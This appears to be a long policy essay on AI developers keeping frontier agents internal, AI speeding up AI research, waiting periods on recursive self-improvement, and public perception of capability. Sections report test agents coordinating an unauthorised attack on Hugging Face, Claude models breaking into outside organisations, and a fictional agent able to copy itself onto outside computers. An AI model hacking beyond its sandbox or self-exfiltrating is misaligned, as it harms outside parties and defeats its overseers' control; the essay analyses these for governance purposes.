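In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued that the systems outside researchers understand least are those that companies use only internally. It said that a company that automated its own research could make very fast progress without anyone outside noticing. Apollo worried that a model with harmful goals might pass them on to its successors, and that the company might become too powerful for democratic control. It admitted that outsiders know little about how companies use their own models, so it was warning about possible developments rather than reporting observed ones.

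*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) names three ways in which internal use differs from release: how the developer configures the model, what the model can access and what work it does. A customer's agent normally runs behind filters and can access only that customer's files. The developer's employees might run the same model without filters, connect it to the company's own code and have it help train the next model. If the agent makes a subtle mistake in that training, every later model could inherit it. Customers also complain publicly when a product goes wrong, but outsiders get no such signal about problems in internal use.

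A developer's lead could grow if it uses a stronger agent than its rivals can. Suppose a developer's unreleased agent doubles the speed of its research, while a rival uses a weaker public agent that makes its research 1.5 times as fast. In six months, the developer does research that would previously have taken a year, and the rival does research that would have taken nine months. The developer's lead grows by three months' worth of work at the old speed, even if both companies have equally good researchers and the same number of chips.

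The complaint became more specific in June 2026, when Anthropic limited what Claude Fable 5 would do for outside AI researchers. According to Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its top model for frontier research. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would also hinder people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Such limits can give a developer a lasting advantage because they stay in place after general release.

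Some people inside the industry share the broader concern about power. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy or the basic structure of society. He was giving his own views and did not discuss staged release.

### AI 2027, a fictional example

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) described month by month how a company might gain such an advantage. The scenario is fiction, but they intended it as a forecast and drew on trends, expert comments and about 25 role-playing exercises. They invented its leading developer, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one.

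OpenBrain starts using Agent-1 for its own research in late 2025 and releases it in early 2026, after several competitors have matched its previous public model. By then OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In late 2026 it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much. Its next agent, Agent-2, triples the speed of algorithmic progress in January 2027, but the company's safety team finds that the agent might be able to copy itself onto outside computers and survive there. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for withholding Agent-2, although it mainly wants to use the agent for research. Agent-3, which follows in March, also stays inside the company.

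Only a small team, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen US officials are supposed to know what Agent-2 can do, but Chinese spies also know, and they steal its weights in February. The public therefore gets no warning about an agent that the Chinese government, the one most eager to copy it, already has. OpenBrain also releases Agent-1 only when competition forces it to, so the public can learn more from the release date about OpenBrain's rivals than about what OpenBrain has not released.

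In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in its scenario. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but the group thought this a worse indicator. At 65% of the pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. The group expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI. Its forecasters had thought 2027 the most likely year but never claimed it was certain, and their median forecasts were somewhat later.

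FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had studied the scenario's models and expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. It also noted that two of the authors had moved their predicted dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in November that AI was speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In the scenario, OpenBrain doubles its pace of research with the last version of Agent-1, around the end of 2026. Mowshowitz compared this with an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate by October 2026. The two figures measure different things, since the scenario counts only better algorithms and the estimate uses models' test scores, which also rise with computing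 power.

Nobody can yet check the prediction that matters most for staged release, because OpenBrain doesn't withhold Agent-2 until January 2027. Up to November 2026, real developers had shared more than OpenBrain. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 outside organisations, and a public model of the same class followed two months later.

### How long developers keep a model to themselves

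The 13-day previews of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began when the first outside users got access and ended when everyone else did. The critics care about an earlier interval, from the first internal use to the first outside access. Developers rarely publish the date of first internal use.

AI Productivity's *Anthropic Employees Have Been Testing an Internal System Called Mythos Since February* relayed claims by Claude users that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. This is a weak source, but it gives the best available date. If it is right, staff had the model for six weeks before Anthropic announced it to outside partners, and for 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5.

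A review published on 5 November provides firmer evidence about later models. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three recent unreleased models, which it called Models 2, 3 and 4, and an unreleased model from 2022.

| Model | Earliest date known | Outside access | Shortest possible gap |
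|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use by 24 February 2026, according to users | Partners, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Model 2 | Training ended in July 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | 13 weeks |
| Model 3 | Training ended in August or September 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | 5 weeks |
| Model 4 | Training ended in September or October 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | 5 days |

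The last three gaps start at the end of training, though staff may have begun using the models earlier or later. The gaps could also be about to close. Fable 5.2 went on sale four days after METR's report and may be one of these models under another name. Selected partners had already used it by then, so people outside the company may have tried a model described as "unreleased".

A gap of the same length matters more when progress is faster. If Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as they used to, as METR estimated, a 15-week gap covers as much progress as 28 weeks did at the old rate. Developers could therefore shorten the gap and still leave the public further behind than before.

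### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published a measure of how much it relies on its own models. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from almost none in February. Claude "leads" when it carries out a complex task from start to finish on a simple instruction, while people supervise and give general direction. Anthropic said Claude never worked fully autonomously. The company also had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering.

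A version of Claude rated the work using a scoring system from an outside AI company, and people then checked the results. If the rater wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of the work that people had led, the true share would be about 18% rather than a quarter. Such a bias is less likely to explain the rise since February, unless the rater treated the two months differently. Claude may also lead mostly the easier tasks, so leading a quarter of them may not produce a quarter of the progress.

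METR tried to measure the effect on progress directly, using Anthropic's index, which combines many test scores, to compare how quickly the company's models improved before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain. If these figures are right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

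METR said the result might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. AI mostly worked as an assistant and could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. However, METR reported in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

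Staff gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. If AI speeds up half of someone's work twelvefold and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 54% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), so the employee is less than twice as fast overall.

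Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a claim of fourfold productivity. One straightforward reading of the claim is that AI helps as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as on code, without burning out. Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. This is compatible with a doubled rate of progress. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster, which leads to a further gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to 20%. If each gain instead produced a larger one, progress would keep accelerating until something else limited it. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months,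 but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration in released models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged in June that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the rate at 1.7 times the old one, and METR got a higher figure, 1.9, after adding unreleased models. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Mythos had been a single jump and that the rate had otherwise stayed the same. Still, the difference between the two figures is small compared with METR's confidence interval. The public data suggested an acceleration but gave less reason to expect it to last.

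### Harm from agents in testing

An agent can harm outsiders before any customer uses it. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing on supposedly isolated machines. A METR investigation published in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Ball says the agents built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had neither expected nor authorised. OpenAI had a separate incident with an unreleased internal model built for long tasks.

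On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Harmful software from one of them, Mythos 5, ran on 15 outside systems. Of the three models, Opus 4.7 was on public sale at the time of the disclosure, Mythos 5 was available to vetted customers, and the third was internal. The tests went back to April, so a model may have been at an earlier stage of release when it broke in.

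These cases support the critics' claim that withholding an agent doesn't keep its risks inside the company. They are weaker evidence that secrecy caused the harm, since one of Anthropic's three models was on public sale. Because the breaches happened during the developers' own tests, admitting customers more gradually would not have prevented them, though better isolation might have.

### The case for keeping some agents back

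One reply to the critics is that the public often gets nearly the same model. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so for most work a paying customer could test Anthropic's best released model. But AI companies use far more computation than ordinary users do. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, made a rough guess that they use about 10,000 times as much. Whatever the exact ratio, someone running one agent at home will learn little about what 30,000 agents can do together.

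Developers also argue that earlier release would help criminals. This is a good reason to withhold an agent that can write exploits, but a weaker one for withholding information about it. A company could publish a model's test scores, the date staff began using it and how much of the company's research it does, without giving anyone access. Even this disclosure carries risks, because rivals learn what is possible and thieves can use the information to choose what to steal.

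Developers do publish more about their internal models than they used to. Anthropic gave METR the scores of unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff. METR takes no payment for such work, although companies provide it with access and computing credit. But Anthropic could redact anything in the roughly 100-page report, and METR said that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that showing what drove the acceleration would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That argument is strongest for research methods and hardly applies to the dates when models went into internal use.

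Anthropic's own reports have also lagged behind its models. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the company's February risk report covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Mythos Preview. METR did not object to how Anthropic presented its evidence in that report, but thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. After seeing the private version of the next risk report, from August, METR said that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. Outsiders learned this only because Anthropic showed METR the private version. The developers are therefore right that openness has increased, but the published reports still understated the change that critics most wanted to know about.

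### A wait before a new model can help build the next

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants lawmakers to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more powerful model can help build the next. He hopes to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human involvement.

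The effect of a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose developing the next model would take 120 days with the old one. If the new model works s times as fast, waiting w days to use it adds w × (1 − 1/s) days to the development time, provided w is no more than 120.

| Wait | Time to build the next model if the new one doubles the pace | Time if the new one makes it ten times as fast |
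|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

If a new model doubled the pace of research, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the next model by only a week. If it made research ten times as fast, the same wait would roughly double the time to the next model, and a 60-day wait would make it more than five times as long. A wait therefore has little effect while AI is a good assistant and much more if AI comes close to automating research. This fits Amodei's aim of preventing AI progress from "accelerating out of control" better than a wait of only 14 days might suggest.

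The rule needs a clear definition of a new model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so a waiting period would have no obvious start date. A real developer could also make many small improvements, each too small to count as "significantly more powerful". Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 between July and October. If all three had counted, a 90-day wait would have kept Model 2 out of capability research until at least the end of September, when Model 3 was already trained.

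Critics might still want more than a waiting period, which reduces the research advantage a developer gets from an unreleased agent but doesn't require the developer to show the agent to anyone. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which limits what its staff can do with the strongest model. It has paused the general release of new frontier models as well, which leaves the public with the weaker one for longer.

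## What people conclude about AI capability from released agents

OpenAI and its critics both assume that people judge AI by the agents they can use. OpenAI expects a series of releases to teach people roughly how capable AI is, so that each new system surprises them less. The critics expect people's understanding to lag behind what AI can do, because most improvements are too small to notice and the free version of an agent is weaker than the best one.

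Both could be partly right. Let C be the ability of the strongest agent in existence, R the ability of the version a particular person uses, and B the ability that this person believes AI has. The person's error is

C − B = (C − R) + (R − B)

C − R is ability the person can't reach because they use a free plan or the developer restricts the model. R − B is ability they can reach but haven't noticed, and it is negative if they overestimate their agent. Practice with a released agent can reduce R − B but not C − R, which grows whenever a developer trains a stronger agent and doesn't release it.

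### Use, test scores and announcements

Using an agent gives people direct evidence of its ability, but only on the tasks they think to give it. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz judged that for "a thousand household uses" Claude Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most work. He would use Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who asks both models for a polite email to a landlord will get a good email from each and may conclude that AI has stopped improving.

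According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic advised developers at the launch of Fable 5 to start with a task harder than they'd assume earlier Claude models could do, and suggested one they'd expect to take a week. Most people never see such advice, and many have no week-long job that an agent could do.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) stated that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search", and called the gap between how most people used AI and what AI could do "immense". This is an awkward admission for a company that releases systems partly to keep people up to date, since ChatGPT had already been public for three years. However, OpenAI gave no survey evidence for this claim. It was also describing what people do with AI, which is an imperfect guide to what they believe, because someone may know that an agent can write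 software but never need any written.

Tests cover harder tasks than most people try, but the impression their scores give depends on the test and on the older model used for comparison. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that Fable 5 performed 5.7% better than Claude Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index, at double the price. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier. Both reports could be accurate, since Opus 4.8 was 12 days old when Fable 5 came out and Opus 4.5 was more than six months old.

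Announcements can reach people who have no access to a model and can describe tasks those people would never try. But the developer picks the examples and the wording. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) recorded which of 40 mental capacities people attributed to language models. Presenting the models as companions changed people's answers, even though the models were the same.

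### The small-steps argument on an index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It does this because models tend to reach the top of any single test within one to three years, after which the test can't measure further progress. A model needs results on at least four tests to get a score.

A point on the index has no everyday meaning, but a small difference in index score can accompany a large difference in results on a hard test. In Epoch AI's data on individual tests, GPT-5 nano scored 138.8 on the index and solved 8% of a set of FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini scored 142.0 and solved 19%.

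The table gives some of the models that raised the record between March 2023 and April 2026.

| Model | Release | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 127.3–137.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.1–147.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 144.4–153.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 |
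| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |

The record rose by 35.5 points in 22 steps, counting each record-setting model separately even when two came out on the same day. The average step was about 1.6 points, and the largest, by OpenAI's o1, was about 6.2. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counted 17 changes of lead after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which would make the average about 2 points. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

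Suppose users notice only improvements of 5 points or more, a threshold invented for illustration. A user who compares each new record-holder with the one before will miss almost every step. A user who tries AI once in April 2024 and again in April 2026 will see a difference of about 34 points, which is very hard to miss. So small steps hide progress only from people who compare each model with its immediate predecessor. People who follow every launch might then have a worse sense of how far AI has come than people who check every two years, but no one has shown that they do.

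In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz wrote of biology tests that "the frog continues to boil", meaning that capability was rising in steps too small for people to notice. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work teams did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz called the results a modest improvement, although the estimate had nearly doubled. He doubted that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

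The index also can't reliably detect a typical step. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 12 points wide, more than seven times the average step. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models in the same way, so comparisons between neighbouring models may be more reliable than the intervals suggest. Still, an attentive reader would often have had trouble telling whether a new model was really stronger.

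Progress was also uneven. More than a third of the whole rise, 12.7 points, came in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before.

These figures fit the small-steps argument because the usual step was small and the total was large. They don't show what anybody believed, since the index contains only test results. People might have noticed the progress anyway, or missed it for another reason. In July 2025, for example, free users of ChatGPT usually got GPT-4o. Its November 2024 version scored 129.3 on the index, while o3 had already scored 147.1. A free user who judged GPT-4o perfectly would have placed AI about 18 points too low. In the notation above, R − B would be zero and the whole error would come from C − R.

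### What surveys have measured

A survey can show that people's beliefs about agents are out of date only if it includes a question about what agents can do, with a known answer. Most polls cover other topics. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February on how they use and view AI and how they expect it to affect society and themselves. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) covered 2,015 US adults in October and focused on how they felt about AI and how they used it.

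In an April 2026 YouGov survey, 34% of Americans correctly identified "LLM" as "large language model", and 48% weren't sure. People who used AI every day did only slightly better, at 41%, and they may have differed from other people before they ever used AI. Knowing an abbreviation is also a poor measure of knowing what an agent can do.

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 200 US adults, who rated the social abilities of current agents after reading definitions and seeing pictures of chatbots and robots. These ratings can't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the agents unless someone tests the agents on the same abilities.

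Evidence about what people expect from AI in the future is easier to find. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes, who mostly thought that progress in fields such as medicine was probable and that dramatic changes to society were unlikely. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later than others did. This is some evidence against the idea that knowing more about AI simply makes people more impressed by it, but the relationship was weak, and people aren't good judges of their own knowledge.

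Free versions are central to the critics' argument, so a comparison of free users, paying users and non-users would be especially useful. Ipsos (2026) asked 373 people who had used AI for work how they accessed it. A third used a service their employer paid for or provided, and 11% used both that and a personal one. Half chose an answer that covered both "my own personal subscription" and no subscription at all, which combined people who pay for the best available model with people who pay nothing. The question also didn't cover what either group thought AI could do.

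People's opinions about AI's effects are weak evidence of what they think it can do. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter secondraven, argued that most people think about AI in terms familiar from daily life and are fairly positive, while people who consider its effects on society are much more sceptical. It also cited a gap of 50 percentage points between experts and the public in optimism about AI's effect on jobs. A worker could be pessimistic because they think an agent will soon be able to do their job, so the gap doesn't mean that the public underestimates AI.

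### Before-and-after studies

The closest thing to an experiment with a capable system predates the agents of 2025. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) recorded people's opinions before and after they were told that AI had written debate answers. Beforehand, participants mostly said they were familiar with AI and doubted it could contribute much of value to public debates. Those who changed their minds tended to decide that they knew less about AI than they had thought, to become more favourable to its use in debates, and to see a greater need for regulation. In the written comments, 26 people said they couldn't tell AI from humans, 16 expressed surprise or amazement, and one thought the AI was worse.

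This result supports OpenAI's claim that encountering a system can correct a belief. It also suggests that people can have access to capable AI and underestimate it until someone shows them what it can do. But the system wrote text and used no tools, and participants encountered one level of ability rather than a sequence of increasingly capable systems.

A talk can also change opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event that combined a talk with a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. The sample was probably about 90 people, judging from the reported correlations. People who knew less about the subject tended to change their estimates more, with a correlation of −0.38 between prior familiarity and the size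 of the change. The 20-point rise in the median is the largest clear effect in this group of studies, but the audience had chosen to attend, and they heard arguments without seeing or using an agent.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 allowed a before-and-after comparison of officials' views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. With samples of this size, the share giving a particular answer to a yes-or-no question has to change by more than roughly 6 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Even a larger change would not isolate the effect of using ChatGPT, because officials were also exposed to a year of news about AI. ChatGPT's sudden public success also makes it a poor guide to how people respond to a series of small releases.

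A better study would use a control, and researchers could adapt the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants answer questions, read one of several briefing packets and answer again. One packet contains articles about severe risks from AI, to check whether one reading session can change opinions.

Researchers could replace the packets with working agents. One group would try four successive versions of the same agent, and another only the first and the last. Both would then predict which tasks on a list the last version can complete, and the researchers would run the tasks to check. Lower average predictions from the first group would indicate that small steps make progress harder to see. About 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. A third group, limited to the free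 version, would measure the effect of C − R.

No study has yet isolated the effect of staged release in this way. Existing studies show that demonstrations and arguments can change people's minds, which makes OpenAI's prediction plausible. None shows whether people's views keep up with a series of releases.

### Experts have fallen behind too

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In late 2025 it asked them how well the best AI model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%.

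The result looks less dramatic as a number of problems than as a percentage. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. A score of 5 out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 58%, so the forecast falls just outside it. The problems in the test also change regularly, and a later model could do worse on a different set.

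In a September 2025 paper, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

Weak free versions are unlikely to explain experts' errors, since people who study AI for a living can use the strongest public models and read their scores. Small steps between releases, models that stay inside companies, or ordinary caution about extreme forecasts might contribute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that in spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from its first survey. Repeating a question can show how forecasts change as new models come out, but it can't isolate the effect of staged release, because everyone on the panel saw the same releases.

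### GPT-5 and the impression of a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 to free and paying users in August 2025, and many were disappointed. Some had hoped for a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Others missed GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed but soon restored for paying customers. The software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each request also failed for part of the first day, and Altman said this had made the model seem much less intelligent. Some critics took the launch as evidence that AI progress was slowing.

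On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 24.2 points higher than GPT-4 but only 2.9 points higher than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, so people who had used o3 had already seen nearly 90% of the gain since GPT-4. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI looked at the tests that mattered most in each period and found dramatic improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It cautioned that there is no single objective measure of long-term progress.

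Users who found GPT-5 only a little better than OpenAI's previous best model were about right, but those who inferred a general slowdown were wrong, because the record rose by another 11.3 points in the next eight and a half months. GPT-5's release is probably the best real example of the small-steps argument. OpenAI had already given the public most of the improvement in earlier releases, so GPT-5 looked like a minor update despite its famous name. The faulty software and the loss of GPT-4o complicate the example, because they would have annoyed people however strong the model was.

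The step up to GPT-5 should have been much larger for free users who had known only GPT-4o. But many of them had little chance to see the improvement, because GPT-5's index score reflects long reasoning, and free users got very little of it.

### Opinions about a model few could use

People formed opinions of Claude Mythos Preview even though only selected organisations had access to it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei used the model as his main evidence for binding regulation. He recalled that AI had once looked as mundane as a new consumer app to anyone who considered only its current abilities, and that most policymakers had been hard to persuade. He argued that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of national and global strategic importance. He also thought policymakers had become more open to action, and he welcomed the US government's executive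 order on AI.

Dario Amodei's essay appeared the week Anthropic released Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The public had therefore had at most a few days with a model of this class when Amodei treated the matter as proven. Until that week, Anthropic had mostly campaigned for transparency rules.

If Amodei is right about policymakers, two months of reports about a restricted model persuaded them more than three and a half years of public chatbots did. That would count against the idea that people learn about AI mainly by using it. But Amodei is not a neutral witness, and he didn't measure anyone's opinion. The polls can't test his claim either, because Pew finished its survey six weeks before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and YouGov ran its own on the day of the announcement.

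Outsiders could check some of the warnings about hacking without access to the model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Other models or people searching harder may account for some of the increase, but it still makes the warnings hard to dismiss as publicity.

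By June, Anthropic's restricted models were not far ahead of the public ones in every field. Fable 5 scored 161.0 on Epoch's general index, 4.7 points above Claude Opus 4.7 and slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, both of which had been publicly available since April. The index is a poor guide to hacking ability, so these scores don't undermine the warning about hacking. They do suggest that anyone who took "too dangerous to release" to mean a leap in every field overestimated the models.

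### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar interactive tasks, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used features designed by OpenAI. Both scores are from 3 September 2026, the day Astra's rollout began.

The second harness managed the model's context, which is the text and other data the model can use at one time. An agent working through a long task produces more material than it can usefully keep, so the harness must keep some and discard the rest. If the harness discards a rule that the agent worked out 50 moves ago, the agent may have to work it out again. Better context management can therefore raise the score without changing the model's weights.

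A reader who saw only the 99.9% score could easily but wrongly conclude that Astra had gained a new kind of intelligence. OpenAI said that the model "saturates" the test, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. A reader who saw only the 62.7% score would also be misled, thinking that more than a third of the test was still beyond Astra, when the same model could complete nearly all of it with suitable software.

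The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, because the foundation uses the same harness for all of them. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and the best model at the test's launch in March scored about 0.5%, so even the lower score shows a very large rise in six months. The higher score is better evidence of what OpenAI could build with Astra, but customers will get the same result only if their own software manages context as well as OpenAI's does.

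## What a release, or a delay, does to rival developers

Rival developers can learn more from a new agent than the public can, because they know which tasks are hard and have the resources to run thousands of tests. A release also gives them a product to copy and try to beat. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training, and these delays give some evidence of how much a leading developer loses by waiting.

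### How a release affects rivals

A release proves to rivals that an ability can be built. Suppose a rival is considering a research project that would cost $100 million and earn $250 million if it worked. If its managers see a 30% chance of success, the expected return is $75 million and they turn the project down. Once another company sells an agent with the same ability, they may raise their estimate to 80%, and the expected return of $200 million justifies the cost. Credible test scores can have the same effect, so restricting access to a model does little to keep this knowledge from rivals. A release can also prove demand. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the launch of ChatGPT set off a frenzy of investment that reshaped the industry.

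A released agent also produces answers that rivals can use for distillation. At Claude Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $50,000 plus input, a tiny sum compared with the $7.3 billion Anthropic spent on computing capacity in 2025. The rival still needs a capable model to train, and it can copy only what the answers contain. For example, a rival that sent Fable hacking requests would mostly collect answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8. Restricted previews make copying harder because the developer can watch a few dozen accounts closely. After general release, a rival could spread its requests over thousands of accounts.

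A rival that catches up may have used better training methods rather than distillation, which is training on another model's outputs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had in some respects come close to American frontier models at lower cost, though he thought many claims about its threat to US leadership were greatly overstated. To tell whether a rival had used distillation, a developer would need evidence beyond the rival's performance, such as accounts that sent huge numbers of systematic requests.

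If a new agent does the same work as rival agents better or at a lower price, it takes customers from their developers, who then have to improve their own agents or cut prices.

Finally, a release helps rivals estimate the developer's lead. They can run the new agent on their private tests and compare it with their own unreleased models. Under staged release, this shows only the minimum the developer is capable of, because it may have a stronger agent it hasn't released. A rival that judges by the public agent may therefore underestimate how far behind it is.

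### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to study whether teams racing to build the first very powerful AI take more risks when they know more about each other. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Adding a unit of safety therefore lowers a team's score as much as losing a unit of capability.

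The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team's payoff depends on who wins and what happens next:

| Outcome | Payoff to the team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| Another team wins and that team's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. One example has two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

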